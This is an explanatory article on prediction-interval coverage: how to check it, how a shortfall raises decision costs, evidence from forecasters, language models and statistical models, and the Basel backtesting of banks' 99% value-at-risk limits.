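# When Prediction Intervals Cover Less Than They Claim: Nominal and Empirical Coverage in High-Stakes Forecasting

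## What a prediction interval claims, how to check it, and what a shortfall does to a decision

A prediction interval is a range, fixed in advance, that should contain a not-yet-observed value with a stated probability. A weather service may put tomorrow's highest temperature between 14 and 20 degrees at the 95% level. Some intervals have only one end. A bank, for example, may give only an upper limit, the loss it expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. National weather centres, epidemiologists and the organisers of forecasting competitions all use intervals because an interval conveys the uncertainty that a single number leaves out and is easier to understand than a full probability distribution (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025, *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*).

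Over many forecasts, about 95 in 100 outcomes should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. Anyone who keeps the old forecasts and the outcomes can check this by counting, and the count is often far lower. The shortfall matters most when someone has used the end of an interval to decide how much stock, reserve power or capital to hold as a safety margin, because the margin then fails more often than the people who accepted the risk had agreed to.

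### Intervals for values and intervals for averages

People often confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as an average. Suppose a depot's daily orders vary around a steady average with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100 units, and 100 days of records average 1,000 units. If the variation follows a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The uncertainty about the long-run average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, to 100/√100 = 10 units, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 980 to 1,020. A prediction interval for tomorrow's orders also includes the daily variation of 100 units. The combined standard deviation is √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 803 to 1,197.

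With ten thousand days of records, the confidence interval would narrow to 998–1,002, but the prediction interval would barely change. If a manager mistook the first confidence interval for a forecast of the next day's orders, the actual orders would fall inside it on about 15 days in 100.

Statisticians have long argued over what the percentage means for one particular interval. Jerzy Neyman, who invented the confidence interval, held that a finished interval either contains the fixed quantity or does not, so the probability that it does is either 0 or 1. *Confidence as Forecast* (Lee, 2026) treats each interval as a trial that succeeds or fails, with the stated level as its probability of success. A forecaster who is scored on predicting that success does best by giving the stated level, unless some visible feature of the interval, such as its width, points to a different rate. The same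 exception applies to prediction intervals, so a user who can see that today's 95% interval belongs to a kind that often fails has no reason to trust the 95%.

### Coverage, and what an average can hide

Nominal coverage is the forecaster's claimed probability that an interval will contain the outcome. Empirical coverage is the share of past intervals that did contain it, and an outcome outside its interval is a miss. Intervals undercover when their true success rate is below the nominal coverage and overcover when it is above. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) traces undercoverage in confidence intervals to two faults that forecasts can also have. The intervals may be in the right place but too narrow, or they may be in the wrong place.

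Marginal coverage is the coverage rate over all cases, and conditional coverage is the rate within a particular group, place, period or set of circumstances. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write marginal coverage as the average of the groups' coverage rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Marginal coverage can therefore reach the claimed level even when one group falls short, if another group exceeds it.

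Suppose that a 95% interval covers 99% of outcomes on calm days and 70% on bad ones. If a share c of days is calm, overall coverage is 0.99c + 0.70(1 − c), which equals 0.95 when c = 25/29, or 86.2%. A year with 315 calm days and 50 bad ones would therefore have about the claimed 95% coverage, but about 15 of the 18 expected misses would fall on the bad days. Anyone who uses the interval on a bad day faces a miss rate of 30%, six times the nominal 5%.

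Real forecasts show the same pattern. In *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), which concerns university intake, 90% bands of constant width covered 83.3% of outcomes on average, but 92.0% in one fifth of the cases and 65.8% in another. Constant width makes such uneven coverage more likely because easy and hard cases get bands of the same width. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that a period of severe undercoverage after conditions change may barely affect overall coverage if long stable periods surround it. Allen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to group the forecasts by period, region or interval width and measure coverage separately in each group.

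Misses above and below an interval should also be counted separately. A central 95% interval should leave 2.5% of outcomes on each side. If all the misses lie above it, total coverage can be exactly right while outcomes exceed the upper limit twice as often as they should, making any margin based on that limit less safe than intended. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches* (2026) reports coverage separately for each end for this reason.

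### Counting misses

If each forecast succeeds independently with probability c, the number of successes in n forecasts follows a binomial distribution, and the measured share of successes has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). For 100 forecasts with a true coverage of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.0218, or about 2.2 percentage points. A measured coverage of 93% is therefore no evidence against the forecaster. Five misses are expected in such a record. Ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and twenty would practically never occur.

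So a hundred forecasts can reveal that coverage has fallen to 80%, but they cannot settle whether it is 95% or 92%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts. To bring it down to half a point near 90% coverage, *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches* needs about 3,600 simulated datasets. The 50 bad days in the earlier example give a standard error of 3.1 points around a nominal 95%, which is small enough to show that 70% coverage falls short, provided those days are checked separately from the other 315. Bank supervisors have built formal tests on counts of misses, and econometricians have added tests of whether the misses cluster.

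All of this assumes that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, and they seldom do. A storm that makes the three o'clock forecast miss will probably make the four o'clock forecast miss too, so a hundred consecutive hourly forecasts amount to fewer than a hundred independent trials.

For cases that come in groups of m, survey statisticians multiply the variance of the measured share by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between successes within a group. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that the same factor applies to the coverage of a cutoff estimated from grouped data. In one example, 200 cases fall into 50 groups of four, and the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.6. At the 95% level, the correlation between successes is 0.27 and the factor is 1.82, so the 200 cases carry as much information as about 110 independent ones. For a count of hits, this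 factor raises the standard error from 1.5 percentage points to 2.1. The formula needs the correlation between successes because the correlation between scores can be very different. Noonan constructs pairs of uncorrelated scores whose successes at the 90% level have a correlation of 0.44.

For a series in time, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the corresponding formula. The effective number of observations is

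n / [1 + 2 Σ ρ(h)(1 − h/n)],

where ρ(h) is the correlation between successes h steps apart and the sum runs from h = 1 to n − 1. If that correlation fades exponentially with a time constant of ten hours, 1,000 hourly forecasts carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard error at 95% coverage is then 3.1 points, where the naive formula gives 0.7.

Good forecasts can also show this kind of dependence. Two day-ahead forecasts issued an hour apart are exposed to nearly the same surprises. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) notes that even when forecasts made h steps ahead are optimal, their successes may depend on one another up to h − 1 steps apart. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) finds the same limit when it ranks each outcome among the values from a weather ensemble,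 which is a set of parallel simulations.

*Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* (Pinson, McSharry and Madsen, 2010) uses almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds from Horns Rev, a Danish offshore wind farm, as an example. Pinson and colleagues used the distribution of those measurements as the forecast for every hour, so the forecast was perfectly reliable over the whole period by construction. But wind speed changes little from one hour to the next, so outcomes stay above or below a given limit for hours at a time. Over a shorter record, the same forecast could easily cover more or less than its nominal rate. Error bars that assume independence are too short for such data, and anyone who relies on them will reject reliable forecasts. In simulations, a resampling method that preserves the correlation in time produced much better error bars.

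### Why coverage is a poor target on its own

A forecaster can reach any coverage without forecasting. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the forecaster issues the whole number line with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise. The whole line always contains the outcome and the empty set never does, so coverage is exactly 95%. This holds on calm days and bad days alike, so the forecaster passes even a check of conditional coverage without having looked at any data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026), which studies methods for issuing intervals one after another, acknowledges that coverage can be reached by trivial means. It therefore also proves that when the errors are independent draws from one distribution, the interval widths these methods produce settle, on average, at the best constant width. More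 commonly, a forecaster under pressure to reach 95% coverage widens every interval until 95% of them contain the outcome.

A score that rewards an interval for containing the outcome and penalizes it for width can rank a useless forecast above a correctly calibrated one, a problem known as Casella's paradox. Let the loss be λ times the width, minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome. In the version that Askanazi and colleagues work through, one forecaster always issues a single point, which never contains the outcome, and so has a loss of zero. Another issues correctly calibrated 95% intervals for a normal outcome with standard deviation σ and has an expected loss of 3.92λσ − 0.95. This loss is above zero when λσ exceeds about 0.24, so for any given λ, the single point scores better once the outcome is uncertain enough.

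The interval score, which goes back to Winkler's work of 1972, avoids the paradox because its penalty grows with the distance by which the interval misses. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y lies below l, or
(u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y lies above u,

and simply u − l if y lies inside. Lower is better. At the 95% level α is 0.05, so the multiplier is 40. The temperature forecast of 14 to 20 degrees scores 6 if the day reaches 17 degrees and 6 + 40 × 1 = 46 if it reaches 21. A rival's forecast of 12 to 22 degrees scores 10 on both days. If misses of one degree are the only misses, the narrow forecast has the better average as long as they come on fewer than one day in ten.

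A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, the values below which 2.5% and 97.5% of outcomes fall. A user who cares about coverage should still ask for the count of misses as well as the score, because an interval that covers too little can score better than one that covers the claimed share. In a skewed example at the 75% level, Askanazi and colleagues compare an interval of length 0.13 that covers 75% with one of length 0.19 that covers only 70%. The longer interval gets the better expected score, 0.26 against 0.29 (lower is better), because its ends lie closer to the quantiles that leave equal probability on each side. Allen and colleagues split the average score into the uncertainty inherent in the outcome, how well the forecast distinguishes between cases, and a remainder that measures miscalibration.

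### From an interval to a decision

The most direct use of an interval is as a buffer. The depot stocks up to the upper limit and treats the difference from the central forecast as its reserve. An interval can also set a threshold for action, as when a flood service orders an evacuation whenever the upper limit for the river's crest passes the top of the wall. Or it can act as a constraint, so that a controller permits only actions that are safe for every value inside it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this use in safety-critical control. If an action is safe for every value in a set with at least 95% coverage, it is safe with at least 95% probability. If coverage is really 80%, the guaranteed minimum drops to 80%. The action may be safe more often than that, since a value outside the set may be harmless, but the operator no longer has grounds for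 claiming a higher figure. A controller that relies on several intervals at once needs all of them to contain the true values at the same time. This requirement is stricter, and it becomes pressing in automated driving.

How large should a buffer be? The answer depends on two costs. Let each unit of shortage cost s and each unit of surplus cost r, and let F(a) be the probability that demand is no more than a. Now add one unit to a stock of a. With probability 1 − F(a) demand is higher than a and the extra unit saves s; with probability F(a) nobody wants it and it costs r. Adding stock pays as long as s(1 − F(a)) is greater than rF(a). Since F(a) rises with a, the gain runs out where

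F(a) = s / (s + r).

Operations researchers know this as the solution to the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) derives it differently, by writing the expected cost as an integral whose slope changes sign at that quantile.

If a unit of shortage costs the same as a unit of surplus, the best stock level is the median of demand. If shortage costs 9 times as much, the best level is the 90% quantile. If it costs 39 times as much, the best level is the 97.5% quantile (39/40), which is the upper end of a central 95% interval. Anyone who stocks up to that upper end is therefore acting as if shortage cost 39 times as much as surplus, whether or not they have calculated the ratio.

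The interval score is made up of the same costs. Because u − l equals (u − y) + (y − l), the score of a 95% interval is the sum of two newsvendor costs. One is the cost of stocking u units when a unit of shortage costs 39 times as much as a unit of surplus, and the other is the cost of stocking l units with that ratio reversed. For someone who faces those costs, a difference in average interval score is the average difference in money lost.

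### A claimed 95% that covers 80%

In the depot example, the forecast for tomorrow is 1,000 units, with a claimed standard deviation of 100. Each missing unit costs $39 and each surplus unit costs $1. The claimed 95% interval is 804 to 1,196, and at these costs the depot stocks the upper limit, 1,196. Suppose the errors are normal and centred on zero, as the forecaster says, but the intervals cover only 80% of outcomes.

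Under the normal distribution, a central 80% interval extends 1.282 standard deviations to each side of the mean. The interval's half-width of 196 units is therefore 1.282 true standard deviations, not the 1.96 the forecaster assumed. The true standard deviation is 196/1.282 = 153 units, which is 1.53 times the claimed 100. Orders exceed the upper limit on 10% of days instead of 2.5%.

Demand also exceeds the limit by a larger amount. For normal errors with standard deviation σ and a limit k standard deviations above the forecast, the expected excess, averaged over all days, is σ[φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))], where φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k and Φ(k) is the probability below k. With the forecaster's claimed standard deviation of 100, this is 100 × (0.05845 − 1.96 × 0.025) = 0.94 units a day. With the true standard deviation of 153, it is 153 × (0.1755 − 1.282 × 0.10) = 7.24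 units a day, about 7.7 times as much. Shortages occur on four times as many days as claimed, and the average shortage on those days is 72 units instead of 38.

| | Stock above forecast | Days short | Average units short per day | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecaster's claim implies | 196 | 2.5% | 0.94 | $234 |
| What happens with the claimed interval | 196 | 10% | 7.24 | $486 |
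| What a correct interval would give | 300 | 2.5% | 1.44 | $358 |

The manager budgets for $234 a day and pays $486. Orders are more variable than anyone thought, which would raise the cost to $358 even with the best possible stock level. The other $128 comes from relying on the interval and so holding the wrong amount of stock. A limit that holds on 90% of days would suit a firm whose shortages cost nine times as much as its surpluses, but this firm's cost 39 times as much.

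The factor of 7.7 assumes that errors are normally distributed. If their distribution has heavier tails, with rare but very large errors, the amount beyond the limit can grow by much more. Coverage doesn't measure the size of misses, so two sets of intervals with the same 80% coverage can lead to very different losses.

### When a shortfall changes nothing, and what excess width costs

Undercoverage does not always change a decision. Suppose the flood service's wall stands at 5 metres, and the service claims a standard deviation of 0.30 metres for its crest forecast when the true figure is 0.46, the same factor of 1.53. The interval's upper limit passes the wall for forecasts above 4.41 metres with the claimed spread, and above 4.10 with the true spread. At a forecast of 3.5 metres nobody evacuates under either figure, and at 4.6 everybody does. The error changes the decision only for forecasts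 between 4.10 and 4.41 metres. At 4.2 metres, for example, the service does not evacuate, and it believes the chance of water over the wall is 0.4% when it is really 4%.

Errors in an interval can also have no effect when the available choices are coarse. If the depot can order only in pallets of 500 units, it needs three pallets whether its limit is 1,196 or 1,300. The effect also depends on which side of the interval the misses fall. If an interval covers 80% because a fifth of outcomes fall below its lower end, the misses do not weaken a buffer against high demand, though the firm will carry more stock than it needs. A decision based only on the central forecast is the same at any coverage. Low coverage is therefore a warning, but the damage it does depends on the decision's own limits and costs.

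Overcoverage also costs money. If the depot's true spread is about 65 units, smaller than the claimed spread by a factor of 1.53, its 95% intervals cover 99.7% of outcomes. Stocking 1,196 units then costs $197 a day, $44 more than the $153 that the right amount would cost. That excess is about a third of the $128 a day that the opposite error costs. Because shortages are so expensive here, a manager who doubts the forecaster has good reason to err toward wider intervals. That reason weakens as the cost of a shortage gets closer to the cost of a surplus.

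If the flood service overstates the spread, it raises false alarms. If the true standard deviation is 0.20 metres, it evacuates the town at every forecast between 4.41 and 4.61 metres, although its own 2.5% rule does not call for evacuation. When the interval is used as a constraint, extra width rules out more actions, and a controller given the whole number line as its interval could permit only actions that are safe at every value.

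## How far intervals fall short in practice, and why

*Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that when people are asked for 90% intervals, their ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Psychologists call this overprecision, which means putting too much probability near a favoured answer and too little far from it. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory quizzes, where nobody loses money by being wrong. Professional forecasters have more at stake, and some have left long public records.

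### Economists and epidemiologists

Each quarter, economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, assign probabilities to preset ranges, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%. With a 95% interval, the probability is fixed and the forecaster chooses the range, but both kinds of forecast can be tested by counting how often the outcome falls within the range. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for 16,559 forecasts. The economists reported 53% confidence but were right 23% of the time, according to a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). The researchers found little optimistic bias, so optimism does not explain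 the gap.

An analysis on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, compared the uncertainty that forecasters in the same survey stated with the size of their errors. On average, the two matched for horizons of less than a year but not for longer ones. Economist Marco Del Negro's data ran from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). His result and the Berkeley one can both be true if much of the 30-point gap comes from long-range forecasts. The two measures also differ, because a forecaster can state the right amount of uncertainty on average and still favour the wrong range.

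The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams every week in a common format. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a reliable upper limit for planning beds.

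The 9.7 million forecasts amount to far fewer independent trials, because models that extrapolate recent weeks are likely to miss in the same direction in many states at once when a wave begins. The failure in the growth phases is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for it comes from three waves.

### Language models

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles published before September 2025. No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, then Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions,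 the standard error at 90% coverage is about one percentage point, so even the smallest shortfall, 10.9 points, is far larger than chance would produce.

Coverage was lowest for large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered fewer than half of these larger answers. The models gave wider intervals on questions where their central estimates were poor, but not wide enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered only 68.0% of answers despite its fairly wide intervals, because many of them were in the wrong place.

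More reasoning helped some models. When the models received background information but could not search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 72.6% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78.4% at medium effort and fell to 76.0% at high effort. Newer generations generally did better than older ones from the same company, which gives some reason to expect the gap between nominal and empirical coverage to shrink.

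Companies have since released stronger models, and the evidence on them comes from different kinds of tests. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave models synthetic datasets and asked them, among other things, to estimate the effect of a treatment. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on their realistic exam and answered 96% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Numerical answers were scored partly on the width and misses of the models' intervals. Four other models did better on these answers, though by less than GPT-6 Astra's own score varied between runs. These estimates are not forecasts, because a treatment effect is a fixed quantity, and the pooled score does not show how often the intervals contained the true value.

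Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how a planned change to a machine-learning experiment would alter its result, in 144 cases drawn from 24 tasks. Given only a description of the change, the model produced nominal 80% intervals that covered 51.4% of outcomes. When it also received a written explanation of why the change should work, its intervals were 21% wider but covered 49.3%, a small drop that could be due to chance.

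### Models that forecast from numbers

Statistical and machine-learning models compute their intervals, so the human wish to sound certain has less influence on them, but the intervals still fall short of their nominal coverage. Coverage for TinyCast, a small general-purpose forecasting model, depends on the horizon in the same way as it does for the economists. *TinyCast* (2026) reports that the model's nominal 80% intervals covered 83.0% of outcomes at short horizons, 67.4% at medium ones and 60.0% at long ones. The pooled figure of 68.0% understates coverage at short horizons and overstates it at long ones.

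*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) examines machine-learning models that imitate physics simulations and shows that the same method can come close to its nominal coverage on one physical system but fall far short on another. Before recalibration, 90% intervals from one type of model covered 43% to 87% of outcomes, depending on the system, and those from another type covered 34% to 65%.

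These results are hard to compare directly because their nominal levels differ. If errors are normal and centred on the forecast, the widening factor from the depot example (1.53 for 95% intervals that cover 80%) puts them on one scale.

| Forecasts | Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics emulators, best case (*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*) | 90% | 87% | 1.1 times |
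| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
| Long-horizon series (*TinyCast*) | 80% | 60.0% | 1.5 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, description only (Ning and colleagues) | 80% | 51.4% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| COVID-19 cases in growth phases (Lopez and colleagues) | 95% | below 50% | more than 2.9 times |
| Physics emulators, worst case (*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*) | 90% | 34% | 3.7 times |

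The factors are rough, since real errors are often skewed or off-centre. *TEMPER* (2026), which presents another time-series model, provides one check. It widened the model's nominal 90% intervals and found 79.2% coverage at 1.5 times the original width. From that figure, the normal rule predicts 90.7% coverage at twice the original width, and the measured coverage was 91.7%. However, all the reported coverage figures are multiples of 1/24, so the test may rest on as few as 24 outcomes.

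### Why intervals come out too narrow

Several faults can produce the same low coverage, and they call for different remedies. More data cures some of them and makes another worse.

Estimation error reduces coverage when a forecaster estimates the mean and spread from a small sample and treats both estimates as exact. Suppose the depot has only n days of records, and its analyst reports the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 sample standard deviations as a 95% interval. If orders are normally distributed, the true coverage is the probability that a t-distributed variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom lies within 1.96/√(1 + 1/n) of zero, which is 85% for five days, 91% for ten and 94.6% for a hundred.

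Ignoring the uncertainty in an estimate can reduce coverage far more in complicated models. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested methods for estimating rates in small groups of survey respondents. One was an empirical-Bayes method, which estimates from the data how similar the groups are and then treats that estimate as known. In one simulated scenario, its intervals contained the true rate 26% of the time. Kim replaced it with a fully Bayesian version, whose intervals include the uncertainty about how similar the groups are.

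**Bias that stays.** Extra data narrows an interval for an average or a rate, but it does not move an interval that a wrong assumption has put in the wrong place. If the estimate has a bias b and a standard error s, a nominal 95% interval covers

Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s).

If the bias is half a standard error, a nominal 95% interval has 92% coverage. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error, so the same bias now equals one standard error and coverage falls to 83%. Quadrupling the sample again reduces coverage to 48%.

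Kim's main experiment shows this with real data. Kim drew samples of 50 to 800 people from a Korean media survey of 8,675 and estimated the share of users in 14 sex and age groups for eight services such as YouTube. The full survey supplied the true shares. A multilevel model, which pulls each group's estimate toward the others, had 85.8% coverage at a nominal 95% with 50 respondents and 81.9% with 800, even though its average error on six of the eight services fell from 8.8 percentage points to 3.0. Coverage of the next year's shares was lower and fell more, from about 69% to 52%.

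Kim predicted in a preregistered plan that coverage would be worst in the smallest samples. This held in only six of twelve comparisons. In the other six, including all three for the multilevel model, the shortfall grew with sample size. Kim attributes this to intervals that narrow while the bias remains.

Extra data barely narrows a prediction interval for a single outcome, which partly protects its coverage from bias. A bias of 10 units hardly matters to a depot whose daily orders vary by 100 units, but a bias as large as the variation matters a great deal. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes such a case, in which one model that did not correct for selective publication gave the narrowest intervals in nearly all simulated scenarios but rarely the best coverage, because its central forecasts were biased.

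Coverage can fall because of distribution shift, when conditions change after a forecaster has fitted a model or set the width of its intervals. Mai and Kang (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, forecast first-year intake at Vietnamese degree programmes. Their nominal 90% intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024. For 2025, the ministry abolished early admission rounds and students sat a new graduation exam. The same method's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes that year.

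The intervals narrowed when they should have widened. In 2024, 62.8% of programmes filled exactly their published quota. This made intake look stable, so the model that set the widths cut the average from 65.6 students to 51.2, just as the average error rose from 11.3 to 18.5. In 2025, only 10.4% of programmes filled their quota exactly. The constant-width bands described earlier could not react to the misleading signal and had better average coverage, at 83.3%. Intervals that adapt to recent conditions can thus do worse than constant-width ones when the recent past was unusually calm. Mai and Kang studied only one such change, and nearly half of the universities had not published their 2025 intake, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

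Many models assume normally distributed errors, but real errors include more extreme values, so the models' tails are too thin. The effect on coverage depends heavily on the nominal level. If errors follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, and the forecaster uses the correct standard deviation, a normal 95% interval still covers 95.0% of outcomes. However, the normal 99% interval covers 97.8%, with more than twice as many misses as claimed, and the normal 99.9% interval covers 99.0%, with nearly ten times as many. A good record at 95% is therefore weak evidence about coverage at 99% or beyond, where banks set their loss limits.

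Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, compared the two assumptions using models that simulate many possible futures for a stock index and derive an interval for its volatility from the results. One version draws the random shocks from a normal distribution, and the other draws them from the model's own past errors, which keep the extremes. Parrella and Wu also widened the intervals by a separate rule. On simulated heavy-tailed data and four US stock indices from 2020 to 2025, using past errors helped, but coverage came closest to nominal when one of the models combined them with the extra widening.

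Intervals are too narrow when their width is based on a model's errors on the data used to fit it, because those errors are smaller than its errors on new cases. For a regression with p coefficients fitted to n cases, the variance of the fitted errors is about σ²(1 − p/n), and the variance for similar new cases is about σ²(1 + p/n). With 10 coefficients and 50 cases, a nominal 95% interval of ±1.96 times the standard deviation of the fitted errors covers about 89% of new outcomes. An analyst who tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest errors underestimates the error on new cases even more, because part of that model's advantage is luck.

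In Mai and Kang's 2024 results, coverage was 92.4% and the average interval was 85.8 students wide when they used separate universities for fitting the model, setting the width and testing. When they set the width from errors that had already been used to build the model, coverage fell by about three points to 89.3%, and the average width fell by nearly a quarter to 65.6 students. This reuse does not explain the 2025 failure, since the version with separate universities did slightly worse that year, with 71.7% coverage.

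Forecasters have a reason to prefer narrow ranges, because a client can see at once that a range is wide but needs dozens of outcomes to see that a narrow one misses too often. This motive is difficult to separate from plain overconfidence, but results from language models offer a hint. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without naming a level, the models gave more informative ranges, but GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Those ranges didn't miss a stated target, since the models hadn't been asked for 90% coverage, but a reader could easily take them for safe limits.

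In an experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people's 50% intervals were too narrow on questions where they might have wanted a particular answer to be true. The intervals contained the right answer 46.6% of the time on politically charged questions and 42.0% of the time on a question about the subjects' own performance. When subjects guessed a random number between 0 and 100, their intervals contained it 54.6% of the time. A general preference for narrow ranges should have made those intervals too narrow as well, so it does not seem to explain the shortfall on the other questions.

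### Forecasts that reach their nominal coverage

Some intervals reach their nominal coverage on average. For hurricanes, *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) reports that 90% intervals covered 91.7% of wind outcomes and 91.6% of pressure outcomes in storms kept out of the calibration. But when storms intensified rapidly, coverage fell below 90% for every method tested. For Hurricane Otis, which strengthened to Category 5 shortly before it struck Acapulco in 2023, the main method's interval covered most of the storm but missed the largest changes.

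Fertility forecasts offer weaker evidence. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the birth rates of 230 countries and territories. The paper tests the network's 80% and 95% intervals on forecasts up to fifteen years ahead, starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006. These intervals had slightly better interval scores than those of the Bayesian model behind the United Nations' projections, but intervals that cover too little can also score well.

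Overcoverage can be just as unhelpful as undercoverage. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, some intervals reached or exceeded nominal coverage only because they were so wide that they were almost uninformative for one large study of infants.

Undercoverage is common but not universal, and it depends on the method, the horizon and the period. The published record probably exaggerates how common it is, because researchers often report poor coverage to introduce a repair, as *TEMPER* and Parrella and Wu both do. The good results also have a weakness, because they are averages over many storms or programmes. The 2024 intake intervals looked sound until the rules changed. A user who wants to know whether a 95% interval will hold next year needs its record from earlier years in which something changed, and many forecasters have few such years to show.

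## The Basel test of banks' 99% loss limits

Banks build up a forecasting record quickly because one of their main forecasts, value-at-risk (VaR), can be checked every trading day. VaR is a one-sided prediction interval for trading losses. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Regulators allow some banks to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold against such losses. A model that understates risk lowers this requirement, so supervisors compare the models' forecasts with actual trading results.

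The test dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee is an international group of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators write into their own rules. The later version, in the backtesting chapter of *Internal models approach*, keeps the basic design. For each of the most recent 250 trading days, about a year, the test compares the bank's result with its 99% one-day VaR. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions (misses) over that period.

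### What counts as an exception

Capital requirements assume that a bank needs at least ten days to exit a position, but the test uses one-day losses. A risk model estimates the possible loss on a fixed set of positions, while traders change theirs all the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says that after ten days the portfolio may have changed so much that its gain or loss is a poor test of the original limit.

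Trading within the day causes the same problem on a smaller scale, so banks calculate two results. For the hypothetical result, they revalue the previous evening's positions at today's prices. The actual result also includes the day's trading. Both leave out fees and commissions, because steady fee income could hide losses that the model should have predicted. Banks count exceptions separately for each result and report the larger count.

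A day on which the bank cannot produce a result or a VaR figure counts as an exception, so missing data cannot improve the record. A bank may disregard an exception if it traces the loss to a risk factor with too little price data to model. It must already hold separate capital for that factor that exceeds the whole loss, and the supervisor must not object. For example, if the VaR is €1 million and the loss is €1.5 million, separate capital of €0.8 million is not enough, even though it exceeds the €0.5 million difference between the loss and the VaR.

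### Why there are three zones

If exceptions are independent and supervisors rejected every model with five or more in 250 days, an accurate model would fail 10.8% of the time. A model with a true coverage of 97%, which has three times as many exceptions as it should, would pass 12.8% of the time. With a cut-off of seven, an accurate model would fail only 1.4% of the time, but the 97% model would pass 37.5% of the time. With a cut-off of ten, the 97% model would pass 77.9% of the time.

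No cut-off makes both errors rare, so the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold and chose two. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and has no penalty. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the evidence is ambiguous and capital requirements rise with the count. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor raises the requirement automatically and may forbid the bank to use the model. These are the chances of landing in each zone, worked out from the Committee's binomial probabilities:

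| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model almost never falls in the red zone, but a model with twice the claimed rate of exceptions is still rated green in 44% of years. The table's probabilities are for a single count of exceptions, but banks report the larger of two counts, so accurate models reach the amber zone somewhat more often than the table shows.

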